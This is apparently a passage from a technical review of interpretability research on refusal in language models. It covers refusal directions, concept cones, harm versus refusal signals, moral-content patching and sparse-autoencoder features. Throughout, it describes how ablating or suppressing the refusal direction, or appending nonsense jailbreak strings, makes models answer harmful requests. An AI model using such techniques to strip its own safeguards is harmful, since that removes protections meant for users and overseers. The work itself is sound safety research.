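Several checks suggest that ablation did not reduce refusals by damaging the models in general. On most tests of knowledge and reasoning, scores changed by less than a point on average, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points in arithmetic. Llama 3 8B's loss on its own typical replies, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 0.195 to 0.213. Subtracting the direction instead of ablating it lowered refusals about as much but raised the loss to 0.441. When asked to repeat the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb", the ablated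 model did so, which suggests that ablation had not merely blocked the wording of refusals.

The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, on which all 13 models scored between 1.0 and 5.9 points lower. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unmodified Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the ablated version speculated about the government's motives. So the direction affects some replies that correct the user as well as those that decline a request.

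Another experiment suggests that the direction plays a part in refusal even when nobody edits the model's activity. Certain strings of nonsense text, added after a harmful request, make a model answer it. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string suppressed the refusal direction to about its level on harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention components that contribute most to the direction also shifted from the words of the request to the words of the string. The experiment covered only one model and one string, but it traces a route from the request through attention to the refusal direction. A prohibition feature at the request would need a route like this to affect the reply.

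### Counting refusals

Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve stock phrases. According to *CompOrca* (2026), most researchers detect refusals with a list of thirteen phrases from 2023, often unchanged, although its makers designed it to score jailbreaks and later tests found it unreliable even for that.

Phrase-matching mostly errs by missing refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human judgments of 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged as refusals, 93 percent were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, most of them worded indirectly. A language model trained to judge refusals found 92.6 percent of them, with somewhat more false alarms.

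False alarms from phrase-matching seem to depend on where the phrase occurs. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 replies flagged by a phrase filter. All 54 replies that opened with the phrase were refusals. The only errors were four replies about North Korea that used the phrase in the middle of a substantive answer. A list that matches phrases anywhere in a reply, like the one from 2024, can make the same error.

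Phrase-matching does not measure whether a reply is harmful, so Arditi and colleagues also used a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. The two scores sometimes disagree. One ablated model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, politely explained that it is round. Another, asked how to make a bomb, described something closer to a bath bomb. Both replies are harmless and contain no refusal phrase. A third reply opened with "I cannot" but then gave a harmful outline.

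The fall in Llama 3 8B's safety score, from 97 to 15 percent, is better evidence than the fall in its refusal score, because a change of phrasing alone wouldn't make replies harmful. The safety score doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, since refusing to discuss yoga is as safe as answering. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that a harm classifier usually reported less over-refusal in fine-tuned Gemma models than phrase-matching did. It defends phrase-matching as a measure of over-refusal, citing a study in which the method came close to the judgments of three human annotators, but warns that base models don't reliably produce the stock phrases the method looks for.

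### What the direction represents

Ablating the direction stops most refusals, and adding it at ordinary strength causes them, but the direction need not have a clear meaning. The harmful requests in the contrast set are for help with break-ins, phishing and assault, and the harmless ones concern grammar and speeches, so the direction mixes harm, illegality and refusal. Arditi and colleagues also dropped harmful validation requests that a model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse, so the requests they used to choose the direction could not separate harm from refusal.

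In the toy model with three numbers per token, suppose the first number measures harm, the second measures prohibition, and refusal depends on harm alone. The direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) mixes the two. Ablating it changes the activity from (3, 1, 2) to (1.44, −1.08, 2), which cuts the harm value by about half, so the refusal might well disappear. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that prohibition caused the refusal, because r has a higher cosine similarity with prohibition (0.8) than with harm (0.6).

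Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and accept that it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Zhao and colleagues have since reported a separate direction for harm, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes different directions for different kinds of refusal.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, disputed that there is only one refusal direction. They searched for directions with an optimisation method rather than by averaging activity over two sets of prompts. They looked for directions that make refusal steadily more likely when added, and that, when ablated, stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones.

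Ablating directions found by this search did less damage to behavior other than refusal. Ablating the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the new one lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop was 40 percent smaller on average. Some of the damage from ablating the averaged direction therefore probably came from other things mixed into it.

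Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone with n dimensions contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. The weights cannot be negative, because subtracting a vector that promotes refusal would work against the others. Every direction inside the cone should control refusal, and the researchers checked this on 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, though, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller models.

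Directions at right angles to each other may still belong to one mechanism. In the toy model, v = (0.8, −0.6, 0) is at right angles to r, so ablating v from the activity (3, 1, 2) leaves the projection on r at 2.6. But suppose a later layer takes the projection on v, which is 1.8, and adds that amount along r. The projection on r then rises to 4.4, but if v has been ablated, it stays at 2.6. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in real models. When they ablated a refusal direction at right angles to the averaged one, the averaged one became weaker in later layers, and ablating the averaged one likewise weakened the other.

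They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions a and b pass it if, at every layer l considered,

cos(h(l), a) is the same with and without ablation of b, and cos(h(l), b) is the same with and without ablation of a

Several refusal directions passed this test, at least approximately. Each worked less well than the one before, but still clearly better than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had more effect than ablating one, and ablating four or more had more effect than ablating the averaged direction. Combining averaged directions from different layers didn't increase the effect in this way, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of the refusal process. One weakness is that the search used the same target replies for every direction, and the researchers had produced most of these replies with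 the averaged direction. They note that the shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

A prohibition feature could affect refusal even if its direction has a low cosine similarity to the standard refusal direction, since the cones contain directions at right angles to the standard one that affect refusal.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply, and this text can contribute to refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested steering on 100 harmful requests that such models had refused. Steering worked less well when the original chain of thought was kept than when the model could rewrite it while being steered. The chain of thought also influenced the reply without any steering. In these models, a feature could therefore affect refusal by changing the reasoning, even if it has little direct effect on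 the reply.

### Refusing because of an instruction

A model can refuse because a request is harmful or because an operator has instructed it to decline every request, which is an explicit prohibition. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling et al., 2026) compared these two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They asked how many directions a researcher needs in order to control each kind, and whether adding and removing need the same number. A reply counts as a success only if it changes as intended and still makes sense. With M = 1 for a refusal (otherwise 0) and Q = 1 for a coherent reply (otherwise 0), the scores for k directions are

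S_add(k) = average of M × Q

S_remove(k) = average of (1 − M) × Q

The factor Q prevents gibberish from counting as a successful removal. The steering dimensionality of a behaviour is the number of directions at which control is reliable and both scores stop improving. Wang and colleagues tried one, two, three and five directions.

For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough both to add refusals and to remove them. This agrees with the 2024 result and doesn't contradict the finding of cones, because one direction can be enough even if many others would also work. Wang and colleagues also found that different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well.

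However, ablating these directions did little to stop refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted a second set of directions from 200 pairs of replies, each containing a refusal and an answer to the same harmless question. Because the question is the same within each pair, harm cannot be part of the difference. Even five of these directions did not give reliable control. In Llama, adding more than about three did not increase the effect, and removing them was ineffective in all four test settings, which combined harmful or harmless requests with different instructions. In Qwen, removing them changed some refusals but made many replies incoherent.

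Wang and colleagues conclude that instructed refusal has a more complex geometry. But they took the second set of directions from the ends of finished replies, which could also explain the result. Activity there could reflect a refusal the model has already written, and removing a record of the refusal wouldn't necessarily prevent one. The failure of the harm-based direction doesn't have this problem and is more informative, though it comes from only two fairly small models.

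Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B and tested the model with and without its default system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that forbids harmful, unethical and illegal content. The model gave harmful replies to 79.9 percent of 159 test requests without the prompt, but to only 22.6 percent with it. The same prompt made little difference in Qwen 7B and 14B, so its wording alone does not explain the result. In some models, a written prohibition seems to support refusals that do not depend on the usual direction. A prohibition feature might matter mainly for these refusals, and in that case researchers who tested it only on plainly harmful requests would miss its effect.

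### The same direction in other languages

If the direction depended on English words such as "illegal" or "sorry", it should fail in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, a different group (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated the English prompts into 13 languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Polish and Yoruba. They translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard, a trained classifier, instead of phrase lists to judge whether each was a refusal.

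Ablating the English direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests in every language. Ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction did the same, with compliance near or above 90 percent in most languages. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar transfer between English and Chinese in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

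Because the direction transfers across languages, it is unlikely to track particular English words, so a feature that is active only on "banned" could at most be one of its inputs. The transfer doesn't show whether the direction represents harm, illegality or refusal, because a translated request for help with a burglary is still harmful, illegal and likely to be refused.

A shared direction also doesn't guarantee that a model is equally safe in every language. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of the harmful requests in English and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two tight, distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba,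 so the score doesn't fully explain the gaps in compliance.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Before any intervention the model complied with 25 percent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. High starting rates leave little room for an increase, so she measured the share of the remaining room that ablation used up:

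Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99. Ablating the Belarusian direction also worked well in English. The directions from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any of the four languages, including their own. Compliance with Bashkir requests was 0.88 before the Bashkir direction was ablated and 0.72 after.

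Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, but subtracting its activations on harmless requests from those on harmful requests in the same language doesn't produce a direction that controls refusal. In both languages, the model rarely refuses and barely separates harmful from harmless requests, so the failure could come from a weak refusal signal, a weak harm signal or both.

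## Separating harm, moral judgment and refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The exceptions are mistakes, in which a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused a user who asked for the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". Zhao and colleagues used mistakes of both kinds to find where a model represents harm and where it represents refusal.

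### Harm at the end of the request, refusal before the reply

They measured the activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B had all refused less often without the template's closing markers. This suggested that much of the refusal signal forms at those markers and that the activity just before them might represent something else.

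At each of the two tokens, they averaged the activity over harmful requests that the model refused (μ₁) and over harmless requests that it answered (μ₂). They then took the requests on which the model had made a mistake and scored which average the activity h resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

If the activity tracks harm, a harmful request that the model answered should score above zero, and a harmless one that it refused should score below zero. If the activity tracks refusal, the signs should be reversed. At the last token of the request, the scores mostly followed harm in all three models. At the last token of the template, they followed refusal, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, and only at the last token of the request did the scores for both kinds of mistake follow harm in every model.

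The refused harmless requests come from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions with alarming words such as "kill" and "strangle". Many of the answered harmful ones come from SORRY-Bench, because the models refuse nearly everything in the other two collections. The mistakes are therefore not a random sample of requests. Requests that a model tends to answer may differ from the rest in topic or severity, and the scores could partly reflect that difference. The choice of token also has a drawback. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the identity of a request's last token explained how strongly the request projected onto a harm direction read at that token.

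Subtracting the averages at each token gives a harm direction and a refusal direction, whose cosine similarity in Llama 2 is only about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues added each direction to harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harm direction raised the refusal rate to 94 percent at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100 percent. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harm direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models use the harm signal when they refuse, but that it isn't always enough by itself to cause a refusal.

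### The reply-inversion test

Both directions can cause refusals, so counting refusals can't show that the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a task in which a harm signal and a refusal signal should have opposite effects on the reply.

They start with a harmless instruction, such as one about killing the lights in a room. They append a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No". They then add the harm direction to the model's activations. If the direction represents harm, the answer should change to "Certainly", even though that word usually opens a helpful reply, and if it only promotes refusal, the answer should stay "No". They repeat the test with the refusal direction. Finally, they run it on harmful instructions, where the model normally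 answers "Certainly", and subtract the directions instead of adding them.

| Instruction | Change to the activity | Usual answer | Answer the change tends to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harm direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harm direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Certainly | Certainly |

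In the third row, subtracting the refusal direction changes the answer from "No" to "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it would make the harmless instruction seem even less harmful, and the answer would stay "No". The change suggests that the direction promotes negative replies over positive ones, whatever the question.

However, Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added only to the earlier tokens. The comparison therefore varies the location as well as the direction, and a direction added right before the reply can change how likely the word "No" is without affecting any judgment. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original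 instruction.

Two other versions of the question, which asked whether the prompt encouraged wrongdoing and whether it conflicted with ethical standards, gave similar results. So the direction also affects answers about wrongdoing and ethics, and "harm" may be too narrow a name for it. No version asked whether the request was illegal or prohibited.

The harm direction also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the harm directions for other categories, while the corresponding refusal directions average 0.89. Zhao and colleagues subtracted several harm directions from requests in the hate category. Subtracting the category's own direction changed the answer to "No" every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for an average over all categories and 32 percent for the direction for political campaigning.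 A general classification of requests as not allowed would presumably be similar across categories, as the refusal directions are, so the refusal direction could partly represent such a classification. The inversion test can't exclude this because its questions are about harm and ethics rather than permission.

Zhao and colleagues also used the harm scores as a classifier. On prompts that had got Qwen2 to answer harmful requests, it was correct 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Meta's Llama Guard 3. But it identified only 21.5 percent of the sexual content from an OpenAI moderation test. Adding about 50 examples of that category to the harmful average raised this to 94.1 percent. The harm scores therefore depend heavily on which harmful examples researchers average.

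The scores help explain some jailbreaks. Nonsense text and role-play templates mostly lowered the refusal score but often left the harm score high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm score too. So a model can answer a harmful request while still representing it as harmful.

### Harm and refusal across six languages

The same separation appears in a larger model with a different design. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an Indian mixture-of-experts reasoning model. Most of its layers contain 128 small networks and send each token through only a few of them. The researchers used 100 pairs of prompts, each with a malicious request and a benign twin, translated into English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

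In layer 11 of Sarvam-30B, the harm directions from different languages were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English. This complicates an earlier explanation that models refuse less often outside English because they separate harmful requests from harmless ones less well there. Sarvam-30B represents harm in all six languages but still answers many harmful requests in the Indian ones. The earlier explanation may still be partly right, because the harm direction was considerably longer in English (37.4) than in the other languages (22 to 25).

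Kompella and Mahajan then compared the activity at the verdict in replies that refused and replies that complied. The difference was almost at right angles to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer, although individual languages reached 0.15. Its length grew from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18, the last.

Steering results show that the harm direction can affect refusal in this model, although the geometry alone suggests little connection. Adding the direction once, in layer 10, made refusal words more likely when read at that layer, but the effect faded within a few layers and was gone at the output. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step as the model wrote, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests that it had previously answered (95 percent interval 50 to 78), but only 4 percent of the benign requests. A random direction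 of the same length changed about 13 percent of the harmful cases. In a sweep over layers, the effect was strongest in layers 5 to 10 and dropped sharply after layer 11 or 12.

A direction can cause refusals even though it barely overlaps with the refusal direction, as the work on concept cones also found. In Sarvam-30B, harm seems to lead to refusal through the text that the model generates, probably including its written reasoning. Kompella and Mahajan warn that models without such reasoning may work differently. They repeated some of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they couldn't use it to test this part of the account because it doesn't write out its reasoning.

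They also looked for the components that produce the late change. In the last layer, the expert networks promote refusal and attention suppresses it. Halving attention's contribution there made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 9 percent. In Qwen3, a late block of experts also promoted refusal while attention suppressed it, but changing these components affected the refusal rate less.

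### Patching moral content

Harm is only one part of morality. A model can represent a broken promise or an unfair decision as wrong without representing it as dangerous to anyone. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether refusal depends on moral content in general or mostly on harm. The main experiment uses OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

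The moral texts come from three sets: short stories about right and wrong actions, fables, and everyday moral judgments. For each set, subtracting the average activity on neutral texts from the average on moral texts gives a direction. These directions form during pretraining, while the refusal direction forms mostly afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson also computed a judgment direction at the decision token, which is the difference between the activity before an approving answer and before a disapproving one.

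In OLMo-3, the judgment and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.10 at the decision token. Random directions often overlap by more than that, because activity at this token varies along only about 15 effective dimensions. Comparisons with moral content fail there for the same reason. In Reblitz-Richardson's control test, known moral directions overlapped with one another less than a matched set of random directions did. A small overlap between refusal and moral content at the decision token is therefore no evidence that the two are unconnected, and the same would be true of a prohibition direction measured there.

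Patching avoids this problem. The experiment uses pairs of similar requests with opposite moral standing. In one illustrative pair, the first request asks for help to embezzle from an employer and the second asks for help to handle the employer's money honestly. A full patch copies all the relevant activity from one run, A, into the other, B. A restricted patch copies only the part of the difference that lies along k chosen moral directions. In essence,

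h′ = h(B) + Pₖ (h(A) − h(B))

where Pₖ keeps the components along those k directions and removes the rest. In the toy model with three numbers per token, let h(A) = (3, 1, 2) and h(B) = (1, 1, 4), so the difference is (2, 0, −2). If the first number is the only moral direction, the restricted patch adds (2, 0, 0) and gives (3, 1, 4).

Reblitz-Richardson then measured how far each patch moved the activity along the refusal direction and along the judgment direction. The transfer is

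R(k) = change from the restricted patch / change from the full patch

R would be near 1 if moral content accounted for the whole effect and near 0 if it accounted for none of it. The experiment used 42 pairs of requests, 23 from a first run and 19 from a replication.

| Moral directions patched, k | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
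| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Adding moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment but stopped affecting refusal after the first three. Random directions transferred almost nothing. Patching the harm direction alone produced a transfer to refusal of 0.33, slightly more than patching 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and uses little of the other moral content, even though that content is available and affects judgment.

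The evidence for a difference between refusal and judgment is weaker than the table suggests. The paper gives a confidence interval for the gap only for a patch restricted to the three original moral directions. That gap is 0.21, and its interval, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs, and relies instead on the flat shape of the refusal results. Their interval at k = 16 is 0.13 to 0.41, which excludes the judgment figure of 0.66, but this comparison treats the judgment figure as exact. The flat shape did recur in the 19 new pairs, which reached 0.20 at k = 16, compared with 0.27 in the first 23.

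If the harm direction transfers 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, about two-thirds comes from other differences between the paired requests, and most of that lies outside the moral directions too. The embezzlement pair differs in legality, topic words and user intent, any of which could contribute. A feature for prohibition could also contribute, but the experiment doesn't measure how much each factor does.

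The measured outcome is movement along a direction inside the model, and the full patch does not necessarily change the reply. OLMo-3 also refused few requests in a separate test that raised the severity of the user's intent in five steps, reaching only about 17 percent at the top step.

An ablation experiment complicates the separation of moral judgment from refusal. Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction from one layer of OLMo-3 and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 74, while removing any of five random directions changed no decisions. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgment affects refusal or the ablated direction lies close to the one that controls refusal. The method of ablation can matter as much as the direction. Removing the refusal direction at the same layer turned 33 answers into refusals and 17 refusals into answers, but editing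 the model's weights to remove that direction reduced refusals on a similar test from 57.5 percent to zero.

### A different result in Llama

In Llama 3.1 8B, patching moral content had about the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgment (0.79). The harm direction alone gave 0.59. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on moral content well beyond a single harm signal.

The Llama figures come from layer 12, whereas OLMo-3's 0.24 and 0.66 come from layer 16. At layer 12, OLMo-3 scores 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, so much of the apparent contrast between the models comes from comparing different layers. Llama's refusal figure is still about twice OLMo-3's at layer 12. Reblitz-Richardson chose layer 12 because Llama's refusal seems to be determined before layer 16, but acknowledges that the exact layer was a matter of choice.

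Ablation gives some independent support for the difference between the models. Removing the refusal direction from Llama's weights lowered its accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75 to 60.4 percent, while removing random directions left it at about 75. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 7B, removing the refusal direction changed accuracy no more than removing random directions did. Patching in Qwen2.5 gave an intermediate result, with a refusal transfer of 0.54 against 0.38 for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal and judgment differed.

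The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, has no patching results. Its refusal direction is similar to its harm direction, but at the end of the request the two are computed from overlapping sets of prompts, which nearly guarantees that they will be similar. The model's written reasoning affects refusal, since inserting text there that argued a harmless request was harmful made the model refuse in all seven cases tested.

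Reblitz-Richardson also used the reply-inversion method to test whether the harm direction causes judgments of harm. In Qwen2.5 14B, adding the direction changed 33 percent of the replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed 23 percent at first. But in a controlled version that matched the strength of the intervention and included a random direction, the harm direction changed no replies and pushed them slightly toward "safe". Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3 rather than 3.1, so this doesn't replicate their experiment exactly. But they compared the harm direction mainly with the refusal direction rather than with random ones, and the failure makes their result for the Llama family less secure.

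The work is a single-author preprint, and nobody else seems to have repeated the patching test. In its favour, Reblitz-Richardson published the analysis plans in advance and reported results that went against the main claim. For now, the safest conclusion is that models differ in how much moral content affects refusal, though the exact size of the gap in OLMo-3 is uncertain.

### Questions about rules and questions about consequences

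A prohibition is a kind of rule, and the nearest work on how models represent rules concerns moral reasoning. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) used two framings to ask models whether actions in everyday scenarios were acceptable. Rule-framed questions begin with a norm ("Given the social rule that..."), while consequence-framed questions ask the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. In each framing, the correct answer was "acceptable" for half the questions and "unacceptable" for the other half. This design varies the framing and the verdict separately, which the studies of harm and refusal don't do.

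Shi trained one linear probe to tell the framings apart and another to tell the verdicts apart, and used their weights as directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, projections onto the framing direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. Projections onto the verdict direction had a correlation of 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. Results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The two directions would have overlapped if models had a single scale of moral strictness, on which mentioning a rule and judging an action unacceptable both scored high.

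To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, Shi added them at the last token of the prompt and measured

score = log P(acceptable) − log P(unacceptable)

where each P is the total probability of a few words such as "Yes" or "No". At moderate strength, the framing direction moved the score by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 for two random directions. Ablating either direction had almost no selective effect. Shi therefore claims that the directions can influence judgments but not that the model needs them. The steering evidence is also less tidy than these averages suggest. For what appears to be the same intervention in layer 10, on rule-framed questions about acceptable actions, the paper reports a shift of 2.0 toward "acceptable" in one set of results and 1.1 away from it in another.

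It is also unclear whether the framing direction represents rules or just the words used to introduce them. The probe was perfect on questions built from the familiar templates, but its accuracy fell to 59.4 percent on 32 newly written ones. A simple detector with a hand-written list of keywords reached 75 percent. On one source of scenarios, where both kinds of question open with the same phrase, a probe trained on the other sources did little better than chance. On neutral prompts, the framing direction did not correlate with the style of reasoning the model used by itself. The direction may partly reflect the sensitivity to obligation words that Park and colleagues found.

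Shi's directions aren't prohibition features. The verdict direction tracks whether an action is unacceptable, which is closer to moral judgment than to a ban. Many of the norms are recommendations, such as that it is good to care about others. In some of the consequence-framed questions, the model must decide whether circumstances make an action acceptable "despite the general prohibition", so the word "prohibition" is tied to the acceptable verdict rather than the unacceptable one. The model never has to accept or decline a request, so the experiment provides no evidence about refusal.

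### Prohibition without harm

None of these studies separates prohibition from harm. Zhao and colleagues separate harm from refusal, and Kompella and Mahajan do the same in more languages. Reblitz-Richardson separates harm from other moral content, and Shi separates talk of rules from verdicts. In the first three studies, most of the harmful requests also ask for help with something illegal or widely forbidden, and the harmless ones don't. A direction that represented illegality could therefore be mistaken for a harm direction in all three.

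Moral wrongness and illegality are closely tied in Reblitz-Richardson's test of graded severity. The paper illustrates the test's five steps with requests about money, which range from making a monthly budget, through keeping cash deposits below a reporting threshold and hiding income from the tax authority, to money laundering. Each step is meant to be morally worse than the one before, but the steps could equally be a scale of illegality. Some of the directions that the paper uses to represent harm come from this test.

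To tell prohibition from harm, researchers need requests that are forbidden but harmless, or harmful but permitted. Refusals that follow an operator's instruction to decline everything come close, but experiments on them compared refusing with answering rather than forbidden requests with permitted ones. *Don't Say It!* (2026) has a cleaner example of a harmless prohibition. Language models play the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using any of the words on a forbidden list. In one condition, the prompt states the ban. In another, the researchers suppress the forbidden words' concepts inside the model. This changes how the model processes those words but doesn't target the idea of a ban, so even in this setting nobody has tested a feature that represents being forbidden.

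## Switching individual features on and off

Harm and refusal directions may each mix several concepts. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are narrower, and switching them on or off to see whether the model still refuses gives the most direct evidence about which concepts lead to refusal. None of the experiments so far was designed to test a prohibition feature, but features about law and regulation appear in two of them.

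### A harmless request about hugging

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for features in an early layer that affect refusal later on. They used Gemma 2 2B and took its refusal direction r from layer 15, at the last token before the reply. Their measure of refusal is the projection of the activity on r at that point:

m = r · h(15, last token)

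They then computed the gradient of m with respect to the activity in layer 5. At each token t of the prompt, the gradient g(t) is a vector that gives how fast m would rise with each number in the activity there. To score an SAE feature i, they took the dot product of the gradient with the direction dᵢ that the feature contributes, and added the results over all tokens:

score(i) = Σₜ g(t) · dᵢ

In the toy model with three numbers per token, suppose the prompt has one token and the gradient of m at that token is (0.5, −0.2, 0). A feature with direction (1, 0, 0) scores 0.5, so adding one unit of it would raise m by about 0.5. A feature with direction (0, 1, 0) scores −0.2, so adding one unit would lower m by about 0.2. One backward pass is enough to score every feature in the layer, whereas steering with each one in turn would take thousands of runs.

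Lee and colleagues wrote three harmless requests that they meant to be close to the border of refusal, though Gemma answers all of them. For one, "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the highest-scoring feature was for sexual content, followed by features for sexual violence, domination, forms of the verb "pursue", and military operations. The features with the most negative scores included greetings, farewells and social gestures. So features that suggest a harmful reading of the hug would raise m, and features that suggest a friendly one would lower it.

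A gradient only predicts the effect of a small change, so they also steered the model by adding each feature at its highest recorded activation, only at the prompt tokens. With the sexual-content feature added, Gemma declined to produce sexually explicit material. With the domination feature added, it refused, saying that hugging someone without consent is assault. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on m.

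The other two requests were for help running a lab experiment on a new bacterium and getting a client to pay for a service. Features for death and infectious disease made Gemma refuse the first, and features for scams, concealment and fakes made it refuse the second. None of the 15 top-scoring features for the three requests is clearly about rules or bans. One has an automatic label about protests and law enforcement, but its strongest examples follow words about death.

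Several refusals nevertheless cited illegality. For example, with the concealment feature added, Gemma declined to give advice on illegal activities. One reader of the post objected that models may generate such reasons only after the refusal is already determined, but the effect of steering on whether Gemma refuses doesn't depend on the reasons it gives.

The score also ignores how active a feature is. A common alternative, the attribution score, multiplies g(t) · dᵢ by the feature's activation, so an inactive feature scores zero. The sexual-content feature may have been inactive on the hugging request, which Gemma answered. The experiment therefore shows that activating this feature would cause a refusal, but not that the feature has caused any ordinary refusal. Lee and colleagues suspected that gradients would be less informative on requests the model already refuses, because the refusal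 signal may be near its maximum and respond little to small changes. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote the requests by hand, so the results don't show how often such features matter.

### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues studied requests that the models do refuse, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Patching every SAE feature separately would take too long, so they estimated each feature's effect from a gradient:

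effect(i) ≈ (∂m/∂fᵢ) × (fᵢ(B) − fᵢ(A))

Here m is the probability of a word that opens an answer minus the probability of "I", which opens a refusal. A is the run on the refused request, and B is a comparison run. Two different requests, such as the bomb and cake requests, must have similar lengths to be compared, so the experiments instead used a run on the same request with the refusal direction removed as B.

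Selecting features by these estimates alone worked poorly. In Gemma, the top-ranked features often concerned creativity or programming syntax, because the method gives a high score to any feature that affects the first word of the reply. Yeo and colleagues therefore restricted the search to the ten features in each layer most similar to the refusal direction, and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effects. Reversing the sign of these features' activity made both models answer many harmful requests, as measured by a classifier that detects harmful replies.

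This restriction could exclude a prohibition feature that affects refusal but isn't similar to the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how good the refusal direction is.

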